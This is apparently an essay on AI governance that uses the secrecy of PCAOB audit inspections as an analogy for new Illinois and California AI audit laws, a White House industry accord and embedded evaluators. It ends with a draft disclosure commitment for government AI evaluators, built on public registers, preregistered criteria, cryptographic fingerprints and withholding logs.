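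The twelve-month rule encourages firms to repair faults but weakens their incentive to prevent them. Suppose publication would cost a firm $10 million in lost clients and repairing the fault would cost $4 million. Under the rule, the firm will make the repair to avoid publication. If the board published every criticism at once, the firm would lose the $10 million regardless, so it would have less reason to hurry the repair (assuming clients give no credit for late repairs). But a firm that expects inspectors to find the fault would spend up to $10 million to prevent it if publication were certain, and only up to $4 million if it could repair the fault privately after the inspection.

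There is some evidence that firms have reason to fear publication. Albert Nagy, in *PCAOB Quality Control Inspection Reports and Auditor Reputation* (2014), found that audit firms lost market share after the board published criticisms of their quality controls. But his results come from firms that failed to satisfy the board, so they cannot show whether the fixes other firms made privately were effective.

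In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with others whose governments kept its inspectors out. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. This is good evidence for inspection but little evidence on whether the results should be public.

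The delay can also last much longer than twelve months. In October 2011 the board published criticisms of Deloitte's quality controls from a report it had issued in May 2008. Investors had relied on Deloitte's audits for more than three years in the meantime. The board had never before published such criticisms of one of the four largest firms.

The rule also makes the board hard to judge. When a criticism stays private, outsiders cannot tell whether the firm fixed the problem thoroughly or the board accepted a weak fix. The Act exempts the board's inspection files from freedom of information requests, and it keeps disciplinary hearings private unless the board finds good cause to open them and the parties agree.

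Some of this secrecy is necessary. Between 2015 and 2017, current and former PCAOB staff helped people at KPMG obtain confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and KPMG reworked some of those audits before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over this and over cheating on training exams. The case justifies keeping future inspections secret, but not permanently withholding from the public how the board judged a repair.

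In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work into the SEC, but the final law, signed in July, left the PCAOB in place.

### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois became the first US state to require large AI developers to hire an auditor when its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that California and New York already had transparency and reporting rules for these developers but did not require a yearly independent audit.

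The audit duty starts on January 1, 2028, and applies to developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) adds that only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

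The Act requires a summary and a redacted audit report to be published within 30 days, according to a fact sheet by Carahsoft, a technology vendor. The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general also receive them. Unlike under the PCAOB's arrangement, a developer cannot keep a criticism private just by fixing the fault, though how much outsiders learn will depend on the redactions.

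The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own safety framework, a document describing how it manages catastrophic risks. A vague framework is easy to comply with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most developers used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. An auditor could honestly report full compliance with such commitments and still tell readers almost nothing about safety.

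The state offices will also receive information that helps them judge the auditor's competence, because developers must report critical safety incidents to both offices within 72 hours. If a developer has a serious incident a month after a clean audit, officials can compare the incident report with the audit report and ask what the auditor missed. Outsiders would want to know whether officials made that comparison.

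### California's two laws

California enacted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, and neither requires developers to hire one. AB 1405 creates a public registry. From January 1, 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of an AI system's compliance with state law must first register with the state's Government Operations Agency. SB 813 directs the same agency to designate some auditors as "independent verification organizations", a title for those with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks.

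The table sets out who receives what, according to the texts of the laws in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

| Material | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| An auditor's certifications, the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate | The public, through the registry, with trade secrets redacted |
| Each audit report required by AB 1405, with its results, the faults found and the limits of the audit | The company audited |
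| Reports of misconduct by a registered auditor | The agency, which shares them with other state agencies where enforcement requires it |
| The criteria for choosing expert auditors under SB 813 | The public; the agency must develop and publish them by January 1, 2028 |
| An expert auditor's yearly report on its methods and on changes to its funding or governance | The agency and the Legislature |
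| The agency's reasons for approving, rejecting or removing a particular auditor | The auditor gets written notice before removal from the registry; the agency has no duty to publish its reasons |

An audit report under AB 1405 must describe any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. Outsiders especially need this information, since a clean result means little if the developer withheld the relevant system. But under the law, the auditor sends the report only to the developer, so a developer that refused access may be the only one to read about the refusal.

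The agency has a lot of discretion over auditors. It may decline to investigate a complaint, but before removing an auditor it must offer a reasonable opportunity to "cure or contest" the removal. This requirement resembles the PCAOB's rule, but it sets no fixed deadline and doesn't oblige the agency to publish a criticism that the auditor fails to address. An outsider might notice that an auditor was no longer in the registry but might not learn why. When the auditor is a licensed accountant, the agency must pass the case to the California Board of Accountancy, which gives outsiders another public body to watch.

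The Legislature loosened AB 1405 before passing it. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company within twelve months of auditing it. The final law bars the people doing the audit from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could join the developer as soon as that work ends. Lawmakers also dropped a general ban on auditors disclosing confidential information, which leaves auditors freer to publish, although their contracts with developers may still forbid it.

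As lawmakers revised SB 813, they reduced the weight an auditor's verdict would carry in court. In an early version, a developer sued for harm could have defended itself by showing that an approved body had certified its model. A later version gave the developer only a presumption that it had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut. Under the final law, an audit that follows one of the identified standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. This limits the damage a bad audit can do to an injured person's case. It also gives lawyers a reason to examine the auditor's work, which is easier because AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the supporting documents for at least ten years.

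SB 813 has a sensible rule on redactions. An expert auditor may remove material from its yearly report for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or security, but in any published version it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. The auditor must also keep the unredacted report for five years. The agency has no equivalent duty when it withholds information about its own decisions.

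California will publish its criteria for choosing expert auditors, but the federal government had not published its framework for reviewing advanced AI models as of September 9, when a coalition letter released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged President Trump to do so. The framework supports the voluntary reviews that his June 2 executive order set up. Unless the government publishes it, outsiders cannot check whether officials followed their own standards in a particular review.

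### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a one-page document. Each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the work.

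The outside auditor is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the Accord's four promises commits anyone to publish the result. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so each company can apparently choose its auditor and agree with it on how to test.

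The agreement also has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out, though Trump called it "morally binding". The board committee could be a real check inside the company, since it can question and presumably replace the auditor. But directors owe their duties mainly to the company, and the public has no way to know whether the committee asked hard questions.

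The promises became somewhat easier to check in December. Administration officials met the companies on December 3 and announced deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place. They are to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and "will aim to" have the board committees meet by then. Outsiders can check whether a company named an auditor on time, but to judge the audit they would need a report that nobody has promised to release.

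No public office approves the auditors under the Accord, so outsiders have one fewer party to watch but no official to complain to if an auditor does poor work.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Two of the signatories had already gone further in one respect, by committing their companies to embedded outside evaluators. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the commitment in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. An embedded evaluator works inside the company over a long period, while an ordinary one typically gets a nearly finished model for a short test. The embedded evaluator can therefore see decisions as people make them, including decisions not to act, which a finished report rarely records.

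An embedded evaluator, like the dedicated teams that supervise the largest banks, will come to understand the company's systems better but may also start to share the company's view of which risks matter.

How much outsiders gain from embedding an evaluator in a company depends on what the evaluator may publish and whether the company can change or delay the text. A public pledge lets the company settle these terms later. A contract that lets the evaluator publish by a fixed date, with redactions only on listed grounds, would be harder to escape. If the contract were public, readers could also tell whether an evaluator had chosen to stay silent.

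### What developers had promised evaluators

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded the published safety frameworks of twelve AI developers. All twelve scored zero on whether they commit to letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

The researchers graded each framework on 65 criteria, from 0 to 100 percent. Zero means the framework does not mention the subject, 10 percent means it barely acknowledges it, and 100 percent means it meets the highest possible standard. Firm commitments score higher than statements that a company "may" do something. The overall scores, which are weighted averages, ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

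The zeros mean that the frameworks did not mention interference, not that any developer had censored an evaluator. The researchers read only the frameworks, so they would have missed a private contract in which a developer promised an evaluator full freedom. They accept that this method can underrate companies with strong practices and sparse documents, but outsiders cannot rely on promises they have not seen.

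The researchers also calculated that a developer would score 54 percent, three times the median, if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. It would still score zero on freedom from interference because none of the twelve had a provision to copy.

The scores involve judgement, though at least two people reviewed each one. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of one of the twelve companies, the Emirati company G42. Neither the judgement nor SaferAI's involvement matters much for the scores of zero, because people can fairly easily agree that a document never mentions something.

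The study is out of date for at least one company, because it graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026. The new version lets outside experts review some of the company's risk reports and publish their assessment, but only in certain circumstances. This provision would probably score above zero. The Accord adds outside auditors but does not promise them any freedom to publish. In Illinois, developers will not be able to suppress an audit entirely, though they may still dispute how much of it to redact. SB 813 will require California's agency to consider whether an expert auditor reaches its conclusions free from the assessed company's control, which protects the auditor's judgement more clearly than its right to publish.

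### Who should run the most sensitive tests

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations*, studied how nine other regimes divide testing and auditing between public and private evaluators. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Under public oversight, private firms could handle audits of governance and security, as well as tests that only require sending questions to a model.

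They give three grounds: the risks of advanced AI, the sensitivity of the information involved, and the high cost of verifying developers' claims. Sensitivity is perhaps the strongest. An evaluator testing whether a model can help make a chemical weapon needs to know what correct instructions look like, and each private firm with that knowledge could leak it. A public body may also be able to check the model's answers against classified information. It does not depend on developers for contracts, though AISI still relies on their goodwill for access.

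The arrangement would be expensive. Stein and colleagues think a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of employees for evaluations, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences. They also think the bodies running the evaluations would need extensive access to models and facilities.

Moving a test to a public body removes the conflict over fees, but it could also leave outsiders knowing less, because that body may have no duty to publish the results. From 2028, a private auditor's report in Illinois must be published in some form within 30 days, whereas officials could reportedly stop CAISI from publishing by instructing it to. Legislators who assign sensitive tests to a public body would therefore have to write a separate disclosure duty for it.

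A public body could also repeat a random sample of the tests that private auditors run, much as the researchers in Gujarat rechecked pollution readings. It could then publish how often its results matched each auditor's, without revealing anything about the test questions. If it never found a discrepancy, readers would have reason to question the public body's own work.

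## What a disclosure commitment for AI evaluators would contain

A disclosure commitment, whether imposed by a legislature or promised by the AI evaluator, has to specify what the evaluator will publish and when. British MPs proposed much of this content in May 2024, when the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government which models AISI had tested before release, how it had tested them and what it had found. According to Computer Weekly, the committee also wanted to know whether developers had made or declined changes, and which developers had refused access and why.

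The committee asked for a single reply, not a standing commitment. In January 2026, the minister, Kanishka Narayan, was asked in a parliamentary question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access as Google DeepMind. Narayan (2026) answered in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government does not give a "running commentary" on models being tested.

### Why outsiders need a count of tests

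Suppose an evaluator runs 12 tests in a year and four of them find serious problems. It publishes five reports, one of which describes a serious problem. Even if every report is accurate, people who read only the reports will infer that 20 percent of tests find serious problems, when the true figure is 33 percent.

If readers also knew that there had been 12 tests, they would know that seven reports were missing. The true share could be anything from 8 percent, if none of the missing reports described a serious problem, to 67 percent, if all of them did. That range is wide, but readers would at least know not to rely on the 20 percent. If the evaluator also published a one-line result for each test, readers could work out the true figure of 33 percent.

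The count would not prove bad faith. An evaluator that chose five of the 12 reports by lottery would have about a 42 percent chance of publishing at most one with a serious problem. If the same pattern continued for three years, the chance of a lottery producing so few reports of serious problems would fall to about 14 percent. Outsiders would therefore need several years of entries before they could reasonably suspect the evaluator of picking favourable results.

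*Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) points out that leaving out results does not always mislead. A woman who takes 100 pregnancy tests and reports only the one positive result misleads people, but if she takes a pregnancy test and a drug test and reports only the pregnancy test, her claim to be pregnant is no less reliable. An evaluator might likewise have a harmless reason for not reporting a test, such as that it repeated an earlier one, but outsiders can judge the reason only if they know the test took place.

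Evaluators can also selectively publish positive results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a team that runs three trials and publishes only the one with a positive result. An evaluator may prefer reassuring reports if it depends on developers' goodwill, or alarming ones if it wants a bigger budget.

Official totals are too vague to track AISI's testing. Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament in October 2025 that AISI had tested "over 30 models". Narayan gave the same figure in April 2026, so nobody could tell from the two answers whether AISI had tested any new models in between.

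### A draft commitment

The following draft is an illustration. No evaluator has adopted it, and its deadlines are round numbers that an agency could reasonably change.

> **Clause 1. Register.** Before the agency first tests a model, it will add a numbered entry to a public register, giving the date, the kind of risk, the developer and the exact version of the model. It may use a code name for an unreleased model until the developer releases it or one year passes, whichever comes first. The agency will also list the tests it abandons and the developers that refuse access. When its report is due, it will add one line saying whether it found a serious problem.

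The agency has to state exactly which version of a model it tested, because the public may use another version with different safety features. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* calls this a "bait-and-switch" dynamic.

The register also has to include quick tests. In 2024, AISI described a system in which automated tests lasting a few days help decide whether experts should spend weeks examining a model. If the register covered only the longer work, outsiders would never learn about a dangerous model that had passed a careless quick test.

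> **Clause 2. Criteria.** Before it first tests the model, the agency will write down what it will measure, how it will score the answers and which results it would call a serious problem. It will immediately publish a cryptographic fingerprint of this plan in the register, and will publish the plan itself with its report. The report will list every departure from the plan and give the number of prompts and settings staff tried.

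A fingerprint is a short code that lets readers check later whether anyone has changed a text. The rest of the clause calls for public preregistration, which *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) describes as including a time stamp and a report of any divergence from the plan.

AISI's internal plans already cover most of this, including the headline statements staff expect to make. They leave out the final prompts and settings because staff adjust these once they have the model. That is sensible, but the adjustments can change the result, so readers need to know how many versions staff tried. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that journal reviewers ask researchers the same thing. For a dangerous ability, an evaluator can fairly report the best of many attempts, since an attacker would also keep trying, but the number of attempts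 needed still matters.

The definition of a serious problem is probably the most important part of the commitment. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) tested four older models on weapons-related chemistry questions. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70 to 75 percent correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45 percent. If the limit is 60 percent, two of the four models count as a serious problem, but if it is 80 percent, none do. An evaluator that set the limit after seeing the scores could choose which of these findings to report.

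A reporting format called *Evaluation Cards* (2026) goes further and calls for a public, verifiable plan before anyone builds the test. Publishing the plan for a test of dangerous abilities could help developers prepare for it, so the draft requires only a fingerprint of the plan at first. Preregistration can also make projects longer and more stressful, according to *Reproducibility* (2025), although researchers generally recommend it. AISI already bears most of that burden.

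> Clause 3 (Report). Within 30 days of finishing its tests or of the model's release, whichever is later, the agency will publish a report or a signed explanation of why it cannot. If the developer has not released the model within a year of the tests, the agency will treat the model as released. An explanation lapses after six months unless the agency renews it.

A month should usually be enough for AISI, which drafts its report before it gets access to the model. US senators set the same deadline in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), which asked the administration to explain its policy on restricting access to advanced models. They wanted an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. An evaluator could divide its reports the same way.

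A draft commitment can borrow its contents from *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's industry department (ISED) for an international network of government evaluators. The post recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default. At minimum, they should disclose the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflicts of interest. This is a good list, but the post sets no deadline or penalty to enforce it.

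A standard form would make omissions easier to see. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on evaluation reporting and presents a short form with fixed fields. In the form completed for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, every field under safety evaluations and outside risk assessments reads "N.A." Readers might not notice these omissions in an ordinary report. ISED also favours templates but warns that overly rigid ones could encourage gaming.

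Where full publication would be dangerous, Bowen and colleagues want companies to give their complete methods and results to institutes such as AISI, which would publish summaries. At minimum, a company would disclose whether its model had crossed particular thresholds. This is better than relying on the company's own summary, but readers would still depend on the institute to choose the right facts. In the chemistry experiment, for example, GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, and the other three models with 10 to 15 percent. A summary that covered only what the models knew would have made GPT-4o and o1 look equally risky. The institute should therefore publish a fingerprint of the full results with each summary, so that someone can later check the summary against those results.

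> **Clause 4. Withholding log.** The agency will publish a log of everything it leaves out of a report. Each entry will give the kind of material, the ground for withholding it, the official who decided and the date of the next review. The agency may withhold material only to avoid a specific risk of misuse, keep test questions unseen, or protect a developer's trade secrets or classified information. If someone outside the agency ordered the omission, the agency will also name that person's office.

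UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* allows restrictions on "proprietary, sensitive, or national security-related information". The draft omits "sensitive" because the word is broad enough to include results that would only embarrass AISI. TAIRC's *The Case for Publishing Negative Evaluation Results* proposes similarly narrow grounds for withholding results, such as a live security vulnerability or a foreseeable risk that nobody can yet reduce. California's SB 813 already calls for expert auditors to describe what they remove from their published reports.

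The last sentence of the clause responds to White House officials reportedly telling CAISI to stop publishing. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says that Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. With a log, legislators would have known which office to ask.

> Clause 5. An outside reviewer, appointed by the legislature and cleared to read every file, will check each refusal to publish and a random sample of other omissions. The reviewer will publish a verdict within 30 days. The agency may continue to withhold the material but must publish a reply.

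Like the Sentinel in its narrower role, the reviewer would judge only whether the agency had kept its promise. A modest sample would be enough to catch frequent abuse. If one omission in ten were unjustified, a reviewer who checked 20 at random would have about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one. The reviewer could look for tests missing from the register by comparing it with the agency's computing bills and developers' records of access.

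Foreign institutes could provide another check. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) argues that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information with an international network of similar bodies, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. A foreign institute with the full results might notice a misleading summary, though it might keep quiet to preserve the relationship.

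> **Clause 6. Errors.** Within 30 days of discovering that a published result was wrong, or that a test affected people or systems outside the agency, the agency will publish what happened, which decision led to it and whether any staff member had objected. Anyone may report a suspected error through a public form, and the agency will answer within 60 days.

AISI's August 2026 post about its agents' activity on the internet would meet most of these terms, but AISI did not say there whether any colleague had objected. The public form of the commitment comes from Dhar and colleagues, who want developers to name a team that handles challenges, publish a timetable for decisions and correct confirmed mistakes. In September, ten members of the House of Representatives complained about developers' "self-selected public reporting" of incidents, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls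 on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. An evaluator that reports its own errors only when it chooses to is open to the same complaint.

> **Clause 7. Consequence.** If the agency misses a deadline, the reviewer will publish a notice of breach within a week, and the head of the agency will answer for it at a public hearing within 60 days. After a second breach in the same year, the head of the agency will lose a tenth of that year's pay.

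The notice has to be automatic because few outsiders can afford to sue every time a report is late. The Information reported that the Protect Democracy Project did not get the key documents even after reaching an agreement.

Cutting the agency's budget would be a poor penalty because it would mean fewer tests. The Associated Press puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Docking the director's pay avoids this problem, but CAISI's recent directors have not stayed long. The agency dismissed one within days of hiring him in April 2026, his successor left after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. A penalty would also be unfair if the director had obeyed an order from above, so the official who gave the order should then have to attend the hearing.

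An agency could adopt most of the draft now as a published policy. It would need the legislature's help to appoint the reviewer, guarantee the hearing and put the director's pay at risk. Without these provisions, a later director could withdraw the policy.

### How a fingerprint works

Computer scientists call the method behind the fingerprint a cryptographic commitment. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short code. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces a code of 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the text produces a completely different code, and nobody has found two texts that produce the same code.

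1. The agency finishes its plan or report, *m*, and stops editing it.
2. A computer generates a long random value, *r*, which the agency keeps secret.
3. The agency joins the two and calculates the fingerprint, *c = H(r, m)*, where *H* is the hash function.
4. It publishes *c* in the register, with the date.
5. When the report is due, it releases both *m* and *r*.
6. Anyone can repeat the calculation. If the result is *c*, the text is the one the agency had on that date.

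The random value *r*, which outsiders don't know, prevents guessing. If the fingerprint were calculated from the plan alone, outsiders who knew everything in the plan except whether the limit was 50, 60 or 70 percent could calculate a fingerprint for each possibility and see which one matched.

If the agency later has to black out a paragraph, the published report will no longer match its fingerprint. The agency can avoid this by making a separate fingerprint for each part of the report, using a different random value for each. Readers could then check the parts they received and count the parts still withheld.

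The method proves only that nobody altered the text. An agency could still make a fingerprint of a false report, or leave out its worst finding before making one. It could also prepare two contradictory reports, publish fingerprints of both and later release the convenient one, so it should publish only one fingerprint for each register entry. Outsiders should keep their own copies of the fingerprints in case the agency replaces one on its website. The draft also needs a deadline for releasing the text, since an agency that never releases it has proved nothing.

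### Reports may teach misuse

ISED compares publishing everything about misuse tests to handing the public "a step-by-step adversarial playbook". Under the draft, the agency can withhold the method as long as it logs the omission. ISED would have evaluators send the details securely to the developer and to trusted government bodies, and give the public only a general description.

But even a general description can help an attacker. A one-line statement that a model's chemical safeguards failed shows people where to look, and so does a log entry that cites a risk of misuse. The agency could tell the reviewer and withhold both until the developer has fixed the problem, which would require a short exception to the register. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, there may never be a fix. The agency would then have to justify the delay every six months, and neither it nor the reviewer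 could be sure when it was safe to publish.

### Developers may train on published tests

Models learn from text on the internet, so a published test may end up in a later model's training data, and a high score would then show little about the model's ability. Developers can also use published questions to generate similar ones and train on those, so ISED thinks evaluators need to withhold a large proportion of the questions rather than just a few. Banks could exploit published stress-test models in much the same way.

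The draft lets the agency keep its questions secret but requires it to publish what it tested and how it scored the answers. The agency could also release half of an old test and compare each new model's scores on the two halves to check whether the model was trained on the published questions. However, with 100 questions in each half and scores around 80 percent, a gap of less than about 11 percentage points could easily be chance, so the agency might be unable to prove that such training had raised a model's score by ten points.

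Readers also can't check whether secret questions are good, but the outside reviewer could ask experts to inspect them. Even if the questions stay secret, a developer that gets detailed feedback after every test will gradually learn what the evaluator looks for.

### Developers may withdraw voluntary access

This is probably the most serious objection for AISI, which tests unreleased models only because developers let it. A developer that expects a damaging report may decide not to share its next model. The public would then learn less than it does now, and AISI would lose the chance to warn the developer privately.

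The draft makes withdrawal more embarrassing, because the agency must list any developer that refuses access. It also makes cooperation less risky, because developers can rely on code names and the protection of trade secrets. But a developer with a dangerous model may still prefer being listed for refusing access to getting a bad report.

Developers may also refuse access because of pressure from a government. Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek news report relaying Politico, says that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. AISI's director acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that it did not receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, and mentioned that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. So an evaluator can apparently admit to a gap in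 its access and still work with developers. But publicity will do little to change a company's mind if its own government asked it to refuse.

An agency should settle the terms of its disclosure commitment before it signs agreements with developers. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the American framework for voluntary testing is supposed to set out confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. If an agency accepts such requirements first, it might have no right to publish what it later promises to disclose.

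Legislators could instead make testing compulsory. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require the Energy Department to review advanced AI systems. Evaluators conducting compulsory tests would not have to fear losing access, but they could still be as secretive as bank examiners.

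### States may hold back security findings

If a government learns that a new model can break into a common type of computer system, it may want time to repair its own systems before anyone else finds out. It may also want to use the weakness against an adversary. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the American framework's real use is to give the government this head start, which it would want to keep private anyway.

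The draft lets the agency put classified findings in an annex but requires it to publish the rest of the report. According to an article for the Cato Institute, some details need protection, but there is no justification for hiding how the framework defines a "covered model" or what criteria evaluators use. The White House has taken a broader view of secrecy, with a spokesperson saying that just because information is unclassified "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). Under the draft, the agency could withhold unclassified material only on one of the other listed grounds.

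However, officials decide what to classify, so a government that disliked the rule could classify more. The reviewer could object but not release anything. Officials might even withhold a finding, on security grounds, from the company that could fix the problem. AISI wrote in 2024 that it was still working out how to disclose findings to a developer when they might involve national security, and the draft does not settle this.

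Some evaluations may be too secret for the agency to register individually, but it could still publish a yearly count of them. If secret evaluations rose from a tenth of the total to half, outsiders could ask why, but they could not tell from the count whether the models had become more dangerous or the officials more secretive.
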